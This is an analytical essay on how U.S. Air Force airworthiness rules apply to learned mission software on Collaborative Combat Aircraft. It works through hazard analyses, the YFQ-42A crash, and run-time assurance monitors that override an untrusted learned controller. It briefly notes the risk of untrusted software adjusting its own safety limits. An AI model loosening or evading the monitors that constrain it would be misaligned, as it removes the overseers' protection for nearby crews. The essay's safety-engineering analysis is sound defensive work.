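The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) covers remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous aircraft, and being autonomous doesn't qualify an aircraft for a lighter process. It sorts aircraft into five groups by weight, and the two heaviest groups, which would include a jet of several thousand pounds, follow the standard process. Aircraft in those two groups can use a simpler assessment only if they cost less than $1 million to replace and the approval is just for flight tests. The document excludes one-way weapons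 such as cruise missiles, but the Air Force built the CCAs to land and fly again.

### Which updates count

The U.S. Air Force instruction requires an assessment of whether each change to an aircraft's configuration, in software or hardware, is related to airworthiness. The chief engineer records the answer and obtains the technical authority's approval. The Air Force's *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024) explains how to reach that answer.

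An update is related to airworthiness if engineers need to verify compliance with at least one applicable handbook criterion outside the sections on systems engineering and system safety. The chief engineer can't use finished tests, or a lack of planned tests, as a reason to classify an update as unrelated. For an unrelated update, the only airworthiness work the instruction requires is a record that describes the change, states that it is unrelated and has the right official's signature.

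Engineers describe a replacement part by its form, fit, function and interfaces, and a part that matches the old one in all four can usually go straight in. But according to a footnote in the bulletin, a change that affects none of the four may still be related to airworthiness, which is awkward for the Air Force's public argument. If a new version of Hivemind used exactly the same A-GRA messages as the old one and did the same job, its chief engineer would still have to ask whether it affects safety of flight. The unchanged interface would be good evidence that it doesn't, but not enough to settle the question.

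Leaving out the system-safety section, however, makes it easier for an update to avoid airworthiness review. The U.S. Air Force bulletin does not explain the exclusion, but the likely reason is that systems engineering and system safety apply to almost every change, so counting them would make nearly all changes related to airworthiness. An update could therefore alter a hazard that the system-safety team tracks and still count as unrelated to airworthiness if no other criterion needed checking. The system-safety team would still have to deal with that hazard. For critics who worry that updates will escape airworthiness review, this exclusion is better evidence than anything the Air Force has said publicly about A-GRA.

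A change in how an aircraft flies can fall under the airworthiness rules even when the software has no fault. The rules require an assessment of changes in usage, and the glossary's definition of a mission includes how severely its flight profiles load the airframe. For example, a retrained policy might win more simulated fights by turning hard twice as often. If each turn stayed inside the structural limit, flight autonomy would allow all of them, but the wings would use up their fatigue life sooner. Structures engineers would need to assess that effect, even though the update was purely tactical.

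If an update is related to airworthiness, the programme decides whether it is reportable, which affects how senior the approving official must be. Engineers list the credible hazards and estimate the risk each would pose without mitigation. The update is reportable if any of these risks is Serious or High. Engineers with delegated authority can reclassify a non-reportable update as reportable, but not the reverse.

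The technical authority can delegate much of this work, including to engineers at chief-engineer level, so someone close to the programme might sign off a routine tactical update. This helps with speed, but the person deciding whether an update needs outside scrutiny may feel schedule pressure. As some check on this, the more senior delegates must report all such decisions each year, and the technical authority audits how programmes follow the rules.

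The unit hopes to fly new tactics the morning after a debrief, which would be hard if every version needed a fresh assessment. A programme could perhaps agree in advance on a class of updates that need only a quick check, such as changes to search patterns within fixed limits on height, speed and distance from other aircraft. This seems possible, because the instruction lets the technical authority adapt the process to special needs. The programme would have to show that each update belonged to the class.

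### A worked example: holding formation

*MIL-STD-882E* is the U.S. Department of Defense's standard for finding and ranking hazards. The current edition, Change 1, is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard grades hardware risks by severity and probability. LDRA, which makes software-testing tools, explains in its guide to the standard that software has no equivalent of a part that wears out at a known rate. For software, engineers therefore combine severity with how much control the software has.

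The two grades together give a software criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5.

| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can detect the error and intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant: something else must complete each command, with independent protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
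| Influential: the software only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software that holds a CCA 300 feet to the side of a crewed F-22 could cause a collision that kills the pilot, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic.

The next step is to decide how much control the software has, which depends on time. Suppose both jets are flying straight at the same speed when the software wrongly asks for a level turn towards the fighter at 60 degrees of bank. The sideways acceleration is *g* tan 60°, or about 56 feet per second squared. Ignoring the time needed to roll, the CCA covers the 300 feet in

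√(2 × 300 / 56) ≈ 3.3 seconds.

A monitor has less time than that, because it must also cancel the sideways speed the jet has already built up. If the jet can bank equally hard the other way, it spends half the distance speeding up and half slowing down, so the monitor must act within √(300 / 56), or about 2.3 seconds. The time needed to roll shortens this slightly. A fast automatic monitor might catch the error in that time, but a pilot with a tablet would have little chance of doing so.

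When a hazard is catastrophic and nothing can intervene in time, the standard classes the mission software as autonomous, with an index of 1. Adding an independent monitor that is fast enough to intervene makes the software semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1, so the monitor does not by itself reduce the analysis the software needs.

An index of 1 calls for safety analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, followed by in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 calls for the same work except the code analysis.

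The Air Force could argue that the software belongs in the redundant category, which would give it an index of 2. A-GRA partly fits that category, since mission autonomy sends requests and relies on flight autonomy to carry them out. But the category also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition, which a flight-control layer that flew any well-formed request would not provide. Even if the argument succeeded, the software would still need a demanding set of analyses.

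If the programme instead declares that the software has no safety impact, the index falls to 5 and the standard requires no safety-specific analysis or testing. This drop, the largest in the table, depends entirely on the classification. To qualify, software must have no control over safety-significant equipment and must not supply or carry safety-significant information. Software that steers a jet beside a crewed fighter plainly fails that test, but software that chooses a radar mode might pass, unless the aircraft also relies on that radar to avoid traffic.

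The requirements for an index of 1 are particularly hard to meet with trained software, because analysing its code reveals little about its behaviour. The AIAA white paper accepts that tracing requirements in both directions through an AI model "may be impossible". Newer standards for machine learning are meant to provide substitutes.

MIL-STD-882E does not ground an aircraft whose software lacks the full analysis. If the work required for an index of 1 is incomplete, the programme manager must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks a senior official to accept the risk.

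### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) ranks airworthiness risks by severity and by probability per flying hour or per sortie. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of $10 million or more. Air Force leaders initially aimed to buy CCAs for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, which would put each CCA well above that threshold. Losing one over an empty desert could therefore be catastrophic on this scale, even though nobody would be hurt.

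A catastrophic risk is High if its probability is at least one in 100,000 per flying hour, Serious if it is between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and Medium below that. An update that counts as related to airworthiness and could cause a formation collision is therefore reportable unless engineers can estimate the unmitigated probability of a collision at below one in a million. They may take credit for compliance evidence that an airworthiness authority has already approved, which would presumably help a programme whose collision monitor had passed review.

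Flight testing alone could hardly demonstrate a rate this low. Even with no collisions, a programme would need about three million flying hours to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. A fleet of 150 jets, each flying 200 hours a year, would take a century, and the count would arguably start again with each new version of the software. When numbers are not available, the U.S. Air Force bulletin lets engineers use a verbal scale and document their reasons. On that scale, "improbable" means so unlikely that it may never happen in the life of an aircraft.

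The AIAA task force doubted that probability is the right measure for autonomy. Even when a finished network is deterministic, a slightly different situation can produce a drastically different action. The severity scale still works for such software, but the task force thought engineers probably need a substitute for likelihood. Until they have one, the choice between Medium and Serious may depend heavily on expert judgement.

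Independent engineers approve the risk level, but officials responsible for buying the aircraft decide whether to accept the risk. The technical authority reviews Serious and High risks before anyone accepts them, and the head of Air Force Materiel Command also reviews High ones. For major programmes, a 2024 memorandum attached to the U.S. Air Force instruction replaced a series of formal risk acceptances during testing with a single one before first flight. Airworthiness engineers continue their assessments during the tests, but these are "meant to inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign".

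According to the memorandum, partial use of a related change improved the time taken for software updates on the T-7A, a crewed trainer, by 77 per cent. The gain came from a simpler approval process. This is useful evidence for the CCA debate because it suggests the Air Force can speed up software updates considerably without declaring the software irrelevant to safety. The memorandum was due to lapse after a year, and the Air Force planned to rewrite the whole instruction, so the details may have changed.

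The technical authority still decides what kind of approval an aircraft receives. It issues a military type certificate for a design that substantially meets its certification basis, and a military flight release to let a riskier design fly for a limited period, typically during tests. If a fielded aircraft develops a new Serious or High risk, which a bad software update could in principle cause, the authority may withdraw its type certificate and issue a flight release instead.

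The U.S. Air Force's *Non-Standard Airworthiness Assessment* (2023) also allows the technical authority to use a different assessment if the standard one cannot reasonably be done and there is a compelling military need to fly. A learned policy that nobody knew how to analyse fully might qualify in wartime, but the Air Force would then be flying it under an exception that an official had approved on the record.

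### The Italian version

Italy's rules are similar in origin but divide the work more explicitly. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Criteria for the Definition of the Airworthiness Requirements* (2025) applies to all military aircraft that the ministry's airworthiness directorate is responsible for. For aircraft of military design, it starts from the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018), an edition that revised every criterion to align with MIL-HDBK-516C.

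Italian programmes put airworthiness requirements in a certification basis and performance requirements in a separate qualification basis. Intercept software that flew safely but performed badly could therefore meet the certification basis and still fail the qualification basis. The Italian Ministry of Defence also sets airworthiness and safety criteria for loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target, while the American bulletin on uncrewed aircraft excludes any weapon not designed to be recovered. This difference matters little in practice for a reusable jet, and Italy's general rule contains no blanket exemption for mission software either.

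### What the Air Force can claim under these rules

The rules don't allow a blanket exemption for mission software. They allow the narrower policy, in which later updates leave the original approval unchanged, but only for updates that the responsible engineers find unrelated to airworthiness. Whether an update can be made "without impacting airworthiness" would then depend on the engineers' assessment. The July press release goes further than the rules by presenting this as a property of the architecture. Liu and Noble's phrase, "reduced airworthiness impacts", fits the rules much better.

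A certified layer beneath the mission software may also lower the estimated risk of a collision. But as the formation example shows, that layer does not automatically exempt the mission software from analysis.

Learned behaviour makes the narrower policy harder to apply because retraining a network for one function can change how it performs another. If one neural network handles both the radar and the formation, an engineer has no good basis for calling a radar update unrelated until someone has retested the formation behaviour. Suppliers could reduce the problem by training separate networks for separate functions and freezing the safety-critical ones.

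The Air Force has not released the certification basis or the list of safety-critical functions for either of its new jets, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether holding formation is on the list for either jet, or whether the Air Force treats the mission software as part of that function's thread.

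## Can tactical software create a flight hazard?

Tactical software can create a flight hazard because a command may be within the aircraft's abilities and still be dangerous where the aircraft is. Flight autonomy's stall and structural limits concern only the jet itself, but most hazards from tactical software depend on something outside it, such as a crewed fighter, a hillside, an airspace boundary or the distance to the runway. Flight autonomy can block a command on those grounds only if its designers gave it the relevant information and a rule for using it.

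Timing makes this harder. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but is closing too fast to stop. If *v* is the closing speed and *a* is the strongest braking available, the wingman needs

*v*² / 2*a*

of room. At 100 feet per second and half a g of braking, that comes to about 310 feet. A CCA with only 250 feet left before it reaches the minimum distance hasn't broken any limit yet, but braking alone can no longer keep it from doing so. A monitor that checks only whether the aircraft is within its limits right now would pass every command until it was too late.

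### Formation keeping

To join a fighter and stay with it, mission autonomy continually sends small corrections to heading, altitude and speed. Any jet can fly at 360 knots, but a CCA flying at that speed directly behind a leader at 350 knots closes on it at 17 feet per second. Hobbs and colleagues wanted a closing speed below 10 feet per second, or about 6 knots, when the aircraft were 100 to 300 feet apart.

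With margins this small, old data can be dangerous. A jet at 350 knots covers 590 feet every second. If the CCA uses a half-second-old report of the leader's position without correcting for the delay, it will place the leader about 300 feet behind its true position. A CCA crossing ahead of the leader would then have 300 feet less room than it had calculated. Both programs could be working as designed, and flight autonomy would have received an ordinary turn request.

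The pilot of the crewed fighter is most at risk. Besides colliding with the leader, a CCA that flies too close can force it to change course, perhaps towards other traffic. The CCA also has to avoid the leader's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it, which can make a following aircraft lose control. As a rough rule, Hobbs and colleagues kept the wingman at least 50 feet from the path the leader had flown in the past minute. At 350 knots, that path is nearly six nautical miles long, and a check for solid objects alone would not detect the turbulence along it.

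### The 2022 hazard analysis

These figures come from a study of learned formation flying that a team led by the Air Force Research Laboratory carried out before building the software. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer a distant wingman into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman, either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, would carry a safety pilot. A run-time assurance program would override the network if the wingman was about to hit the leader or leave the test area.

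The team used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when no part breaks. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could cause them. They then diagram every controller, human or machine, and the signals that pass between them. For each signal, they ask when it would be dangerous to send it, withhold it, send it too early or too late, or send it for the wrong length of time. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action, and the analysts write a scenario that explains how it could happen and a requirement meant to prevent it. The method suits the question about A-GRA because analysts use it to look for danger in the commands that pass between two working components.

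The study lists five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. It then gives six hazards that could lead to them. Four concern safety of flight, although the software had a tactical job. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the terrain, go out of control, leave its permitted airspace, or manoeuvre too violently for its pilot or structure. The other two hazards are that it could lose the test data or fail to carry out the plan. The team turned each hazard into a safety constraint by stating its opposite, for example that the aircraft must keep a minimum separation.

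The network output pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands. Its most serious unsafe control action was sending a command that would cause one of the four hazards, which could happen if its training had not accounted for them. The team therefore required engineers to penalise such behaviour during training, run the override program during training, or do both. The network could also fail to send a command, so it needed a default output. It could also lose synchronisation with the rest of the aircraft and make the flight unstable, so the components needed to share a clock.

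Other entries deal with bad inputs. The leader might command the wrong position in the formation, and the wingman must refuse to go there if it would be unsafe. One program might send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots. A request for 600 feet per second, about 355 knots, would then be read as 600 knots. A-GRA should largely prevent that mistake, because a shared messaging standard can specify the units.

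Many of the safeguards in the study depend on the safety pilot. If a sensor gives a false position, the pilot can look out of the window. If the override program fails, control passes to the pilot. The pilot also has to watch for jet wash, which the override does not account for. A CCA has nobody aboard, so its designers must replace each of these safeguards with equipment, a remote operator or more distance between aircraft.

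The analysis shows how accidents could happen but not how often they would. The network also commanded pitch and roll, whereas a CCA's mission software may send headings and altitudes, leaving more of the flying to flight autonomy. The hazards aren't unique to machine learning, because a hand-written controller can also send a dangerous command, but learning makes it harder to predict when the software will send one. In 2015, engineers used the same analysis method on Have Raider, an earlier test in which a controller based on conventional control theory automatically joined the same F-16 to a formation.

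In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A through advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron then applied STPA to the XQ-58A, a jet drone with no safety pilot aboard. Bowers and Thomas (2024) report in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that the squadron did this before agents trained by deep reinforcement learning first flew the drone in July 2023. Air Force testers thus treated a learned controller as a possible source of flight hazards well before the first CCA flew.

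The protective software has advanced more slowly. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, published in 2024, describes a safety program that kept an X-62A flown by a neural network clear of another aircraft, but only in simulation. In September 2024, a program on the real X-62A enforced airspace and altitude limits against a human pilot who was trying to break them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues built that program, and their 2026 paper, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, leaves avoiding other aircraft to future work.

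### Combat manoeuvre

In combat, mission autonomy commands hard turns, climbs and dives, and flight autonomy has to keep them from overstressing the aircraft. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, said that for the YFQ-42A the company puts limits on the commands and scales them with speed. This protects against pulling too many g. Alexander did not mention protection against hitting anything, but he may have had no reason to, since the interview was about a crash with a different cause.

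A g limit alone doesn't keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 450 knots needs roughly 1,300 feet to level off with a 5 g pull-up, even if it responds at once. If mission autonomy holds that dive down to 1,000 feet while chasing an opponent, the jet will crash even if every command was within the structural limit. The limit also makes recovery harder because it rules out a sharper pull.

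Human pilots make the same error. Singletary and colleagues describe ground collisions as the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and an automatic system now rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it predicts one. Some of the F-16s that hit the ground were airworthy, which supports the Air Force's position. It has long certified jets that a pilot can fly into a hill, and it relies on training and automatic protection to prevent that. Terrain is also the easiest hazard for flight autonomy to handle on its own, since hills don't move and engineers can load a map of them before take-off. It is not public whether the CCAs have an equivalent of the F-16's system.

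Other aircraft are harder to protect because an intercept requires a CCA to close on one, so a rule against close approaches would interfere with the mission. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that AI agents used live infrared data to direct the X-62A through 27 intercepts in eight flights this year. Infrared sensors measure direction well but distance poorly, so software that relies on one may miscalculate the closing speed.

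Evading a missile creates a different problem because the aircraft has to turn suddenly and hard, perhaps near friendly aircraft. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and the Air Force Test Pilot School trained an agent to do this and flew it on the X-62A in the Have Remy project (The Aviationist, 2026). A wingman that turns in a way its leader doesn't expect is one of the collision scenarios in the 2022 study, and an evasive turn is meant to be hard to predict. The turn puts the crews of any nearby fighters at risk, because they have little chance of reacting in time and an operator has little chance of cancelling it.

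Flights of the X-62A can't establish how dangerous such manoeuvres would be on a CCA. The X-62A carries safety pilots, and its simulation system hands control back to them if the aircraft leaves a restricted set of speeds, angles and loads, so a clean record on the X-62A is partly due to those protections.

### Staying inside assigned airspace

Mission autonomy keeps a CCA inside its block of airspace by sending headings or waypoints. To flight autonomy, a heading that leads out of the block looks the same as one that stays inside it, unless it also has the map. A turn also takes up a lot of room. At speed *V* and bank angle φ, its radius is

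*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ).

At 400 knots and 45 degrees of bank, a jet's turn radius is about 2.3 nautical miles. A jet flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least that far away, so its heading can become dangerous while it is still well inside the boundary.

Boundaries can also change during a flight. The Have Leash team realised that the crew would have to enter new ones as conditions on the test range changed, so they required a check that the aircraft wasn't already too close to the new boundary to avoid crossing it. If a CCA's mission autonomy and flight autonomy each hold a copy of the map, an update that reaches only one of them leaves them with different limits on where the jet may fly.

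Anyone in the neighbouring airspace is at risk. Private pilots can fly in some areas around Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests these aircraft, and they may not be in radio contact with the test team. In a crisis, an aircraft that strays over a border could also appear to be attacking. Hobbs and colleagues included this danger among the consequences of entering prohibited airspace.

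The best public evidence that the hazard is real comes from Maj. Greg Search, a test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first live flight of an "autonomy core" on a CCA, apparently in autumn 2025. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed, and work out which way to turn to stay inside a defined area. Search considered this an easy task for a human or an ordinary autopilot, but the aircraft made what he calls "an inappropriate turn". He then commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that might cause a mid-air collision.

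Search was there to take over if necessary, and a specialist was on call. Search does not say how close any other aircraft was, whether the jet was about to leave its area, or what caused the turn. The software may have chosen badly because of its training, but an ordinary bug, a wrong map or a fault in carrying out the command could have produced the same turn. He points out that even an agent with perfect training data would make errors if its latest update contained a bug.

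The aircraft is also uncertain. Search's biography names the YFQ-42A as the CCA he flew, but the passage about the turn doesn't name an aircraft. In February 2026, General Atomics announced the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission, which is hard to reconcile with an autonomy flight the previous autumn. Search may have been flying something else, or he and the company may define the first flight differently.

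Despite these gaps, the account weakens the claim that mission software has no bearing on flight safety. An experienced test pilot thought that a wrong turn by the agent could lead to a collision, and no lower layer stopped the turn from starting, though one might have intervened if another aircraft had come close. The test team had a safe heading ready in case of trouble, and it seems to have worked.

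A combat crew may not be able to do the same. Search describes a hypothetical fighter pilot at full speed who can send a command to a CCA only once every five minutes. In that time, a CCA at 400 knots flies 33 nautical miles. Without a faster safeguard, it could cross a whole block of airspace and fly well into the next before the pilot could send another command.

Search thinks agents are valuable partly because they find solutions that people would miss, and that operators should judge each surprise on its merits rather than the Air Force banning surprising behaviour. That seems right for tactics, but it is awkward for collision avoidance, which depends on other pilots being able to predict where an aircraft will go. A turn that improves the CCA's position in the fight can still be dangerous if a nearby pilot has planned around a different turn.

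The shape of the airspace may matter too. Search describes a patrol area that loses one corner. A human would make a small change to the route, while an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. He suggests that an agent trained for one mission in a rectangular area could learn a different mission more easily than the same mission in an area of another shape. If so, a change that looks trivial to a planner could take the software outside the conditions its developers tested.

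### Fuel planning

Mission autonomy may create a hazard by failing to end an intercept or patrol while the jet still has enough fuel to get home. Flight autonomy could then hold the requested course and speed perfectly until the engine stops. STPA classes a late or missing order to turn back as an unsafe control action.

Planning software that ignores a headwind can underestimate the fuel a jet needs to return to base. At 400 knots in still air, a jet 200 nautical miles from its base needs 30 minutes to return. Against a 60-knot headwind it needs about 35, and burns roughly 18 per cent more fuel at the same throttle setting. Col. Helfrich's comment that the team was still learning to account for wind is therefore relevant, although he was discussing differences between simulation and flight and did not mention fuel.

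The aircraft is most at risk, followed by anyone underneath it when it comes down. Other pilots could also be in danger if the CCA takes a shortcut home through their airspace. A simple rule in flight autonomy could send the jet home when its fuel fell to a set level. But unless the rule also accounted for which airspace was in use, it might keep the jet from running out of fuel by routing it across another formation's path. Mission autonomy can't plan the return without an accurate fuel reading from the aircraft. The 2022 study lists the leader's fuel report among the signals that could mislead the wingman, since a leader that is low on fuel may go home without much warning.

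The Air Force could keep a human or the flight autonomy in charge of the decision to return. According to Search, however, agents may one day control these aircraft from engine start to the return to base, with humans keeping control of target selection and the use of weapons. Routes home, fuel reserves and the approach to the runway would then depend partly on mission software.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

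Fuel also affects an aircraft's weight and balance, which the autopilot got wrong in the YFQ-42A crash. The aircraft crashed after takeoff and nobody was hurt, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The fault was in flight autonomy, which is supposed to keep the aircraft safe, rather than in mission autonomy.

General Atomics had designed this autopilot for hard manoeuvring. The company's standard autopilot had about 9.3 million flight hours on slower, long-endurance drones, but the new one had made only about 43 flights when Alexander spoke to Trimble at the Berlin air show. The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion, which works backwards from the required motion to the control movements that should produce it, using a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds to its controls.

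That method depends heavily on accurate figures for weight and balance. A heavier aircraft needs more lift for the same manoeuvre and stalls at a higher speed. If a jet weighs 20 per cent more than the figure its autopilot uses, it will stall at a speed about 10 per cent higher than expected. If its centre of gravity, the point about which it balances, is further back than the position set in the autopilot, it will be less stable, and its nose may move more than the autopilot commanded. General Atomics has not published the size or direction of the error, so there is no way to tell which of these effects, if either, brought the aircraft down. Just after take-off, it would have had little speed or height to recover.

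The crash is evidence against relying too much on flight autonomy to block dangerous requests from mission software. Flight autonomy needs accurate data about the aircraft to do this. An autopilot with the wrong weight for the jet may apply the wrong limits, and could then approve a request that the jet can't safely carry out. Nothing published about the accident suggests that mission software sent such a request on 6 April, and the stated cause explains the crash without one.

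Review of the flight software did not prevent the loss, but it would be unfair to call this a failure of completed certification. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (August 2025) listed airworthiness among the things the prototypes were meant to evaluate. The aircraft was a test prototype, and the Air Force was willing to accept more risk in testing than in service. After the loss, Helfrich described the programme as designed to learn even by "failing forward", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

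Neither flight autonomy nor mission software has a long enough flight record to prove much about its safety. Supporters of the Air Force's policy could point out that the one CCA crash with a published cause came from flight autonomy, and that the mission software has since flown several jets in formation. But if the crash was one of the autopilot's 43 flights, its true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1,700 flights to one in eight. A mission program that had flown 43 times without an accident could still have a true accident rate of about one in 15 flights.

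## Can a certified safety layer contain uncertified learned software?

A certified safety layer can keep learned software from causing an accident if engineers can define the hazard as limits, the aircraft can sense the danger in time, and it has a reliable way out. Collisions with the ground fit these conditions well, but collisions with other aircraft fit them less well because the other aircraft moves and may not report its position.

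Run-time assurance, which uses a trusted monitor to override an untrusted controller, gives the Air Force's policy its best technical support. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can verify this safety layer without knowing how the controller works, so they don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. If a CCA had such a layer, a vendor could retrain the aircraft's tactics software overnight and the evidence for the layer would still be valid. They also warn that the layer should add to engineers' confidence in the controller and can't replace it.

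### How the override works

A run-time assurance system has an untrusted controller, a monitor, a switch and a trusted recovery controller. On a CCA the untrusted controller would be the mission autonomy. The other parts would come between it and the control surfaces, probably as part of flight autonomy.

Suppose a learned policy commands a turn towards a crewed fighter. The monitor uses the positions and speeds of both aircraft to predict where they will be a moment later if the CCA makes that turn. It then simulates the recovery, perhaps a hard turn away, from that predicted point. If the recovery would still work, the switch passes the policy's command on unchanged. If the recovery would come too late, the switch discards the command and the recovery controller flies the turn away instead. This cycle repeats ten times a second in the tutorial's simulations.

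The check doesn't depend on why the policy commanded the turn, so the approach suits software that nobody can trace. It would work the same way if the command came from hand-written rules or a human.

The recovery has to end in a state the aircraft can hold for a long time. A jet can't brake to a stop like a car, so designers may have it fly circles in airspace they know is clear. If the monitor can't find a new escape in a given cycle, the jet can fall back on the last one that passed the check.

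Designers also have to decide when to return control to the policy. If they return it as soon as the danger passes, the policy may issue the same command again, and the aircraft can switch back and forth between the two controllers. Some designs therefore continue the recovery until a separate condition is met, such as the end of the manoeuvre or a human operator's approval.

An aircraft can have monitors at several levels. The tutorial describes an uncrewed aircraft with one monitor for stability, another for the commands that steer it between waypoints, a third for the waypoints and a fourth for the tasks it accepts. On a CCA, a monitor between mission autonomy and flight autonomy could reject a heading that would cause a collision with a fighter, while a lower one kept the jet from stalling. The A-GRA interface would be a convenient place for the upper monitor.

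### The safe set and the barrier condition

A wingman can be within its limits but closing too fast to stay within them, so engineers define two sets. In the tutorial's example, the wingman must keep at least 30 metres from its leader. The allowed set contains every combination of positions and speeds in which the gap is at least 30 metres. The smaller safe set contains only the combinations from which the aircraft's controls can keep the gap at least that large from then on.

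To work with this mathematically, engineers define a function *h* of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For a wingman closing on its leader, *h* can be the spare room: the gap, minus the minimum distance, minus the *v*²/2*a* that the wingman needs to stop closing. The control barrier condition is then

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and rises as *h* rises. In words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. An aircraft that starts inside the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves it.

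Suppose a wingman is closing at 100 feet per second with half a g of braking available, and α(*h*) is half of *h* per second. When the margin *h* is 200 feet, it may shrink at 100 feet per second, which is how fast it shrinks with no braking, so the monitor does not intervene. The condition requires half the available braking when the margin is 100 feet and all of it when the margin is zero.

A safety layer that uses this condition is more like a filter than a switch. In each cycle it picks the safe command closest to the policy's command, so the intervention grows gradually and the policy keeps some control. The safety program that kept a network-flown X-62A clear of another aircraft in a 2024 simulation used control barrier functions this way. A switch is cruder, but engineers who have to certify it may prefer its simpler logic.

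The choice of α also affects when and how sharply the safety layer intervenes. With a steep α, the layer lets the policy fly close to the edge of the safe region and then corrects it sharply. The layer intervenes earlier and more gently if α is shallow, but it also restricts some flying that would have been safe.

### A worked example: two jets closing

Suppose a CCA is heading straight for another jet, closing at 100 knots (169 feet per second). The monitor takes one second to detect the danger and start the recovery, a 3 g sideways acceleration. The recovery must move the CCA 500 feet to one side by the time the two would have met.

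At a constant acceleration *a*, an aircraft moves a distance *s* sideways in √(2*s*/*a*) seconds. Since 3 g is about 97 feet per second squared, the manoeuvre takes

√(2 × 500 / 97) ≈ 3.2 seconds.

Adding the one-second reaction time brings the total to 4.2 seconds. The jets close about 710 feet in that time, so the monitor has to act while they are still at least that far apart.

The same 4.2 seconds sets a limit on closing speed at any spacing. Jets 300 feet apart may close at no more than 300 ÷ 4.2, or about 71 feet per second (42 knots). They can still fly 300 feet apart for hours at matched speeds, because the 500 feet is the miss distance the recovery has to create, not a minimum spacing. Under the 2022 hazard analysis, wingmen should close at under 6 knots at this range, so the monitor would rarely interfere with one that was joining up properly.

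These figures depend heavily on the designer's assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Time needed | Trigger distance at 100 knots | Closing speed allowed at 300 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 s | 710 ft | 42 knots |
| The recovery must open only 200 feet | 3.0 s | 510 ft | 59 knots |
| The recovery pulls 5 g sideways | 3.5 s | 590 ft | 51 knots |
| The monitor takes 2 seconds to react | 5.2 s | 880 ft | 34 knots |
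| The other jet turns the same way at 1 g | 4.9 s | 830 ft | 36 knots |

If the other jet turns the same way at 3 g, the two don't separate. A cautious designer who allows for slow reactions and unhelpful turns will want a large buffer, and the CCA then has to give up any tactic that needs a fast, close approach.

Combat makes this tradeoff much harsher. If the 1,200 miles per hour of the X-62A dogfights was a closing speed, the jets would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in little more than a second. A monitor with the numbers above would have broken off the pass at about 7,400 feet, unless it could predict the opponent's path well enough to establish that the jets would miss each other by a wide margin. In a real fight, the opponent would be trying to make that path unpredictable.

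A programme could set large buffers for transit and formation flying, then reduce them for combat. On a CCA, the remote operator could make that change, but may be busy or out of contact. The mission software could also make it, but then the untrusted controller would be adjusting its own limits.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The run-time assurance system with the best record in fighters is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2023, the Air Force had credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and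 Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023).

Auto GCAS uses no machine learning and guards against errors by a human pilot. Nobody can fully verify a pilot, so the system shows that a simple, well-understood monitor can protect an aircraft from a controller that can't be fully verified. A trained pilot almost never flies at the ground, however, so the system only has to catch a rare lapse. It is weaker evidence about learned software, because a policy with a flaw in its training might make the same error on every sortie.

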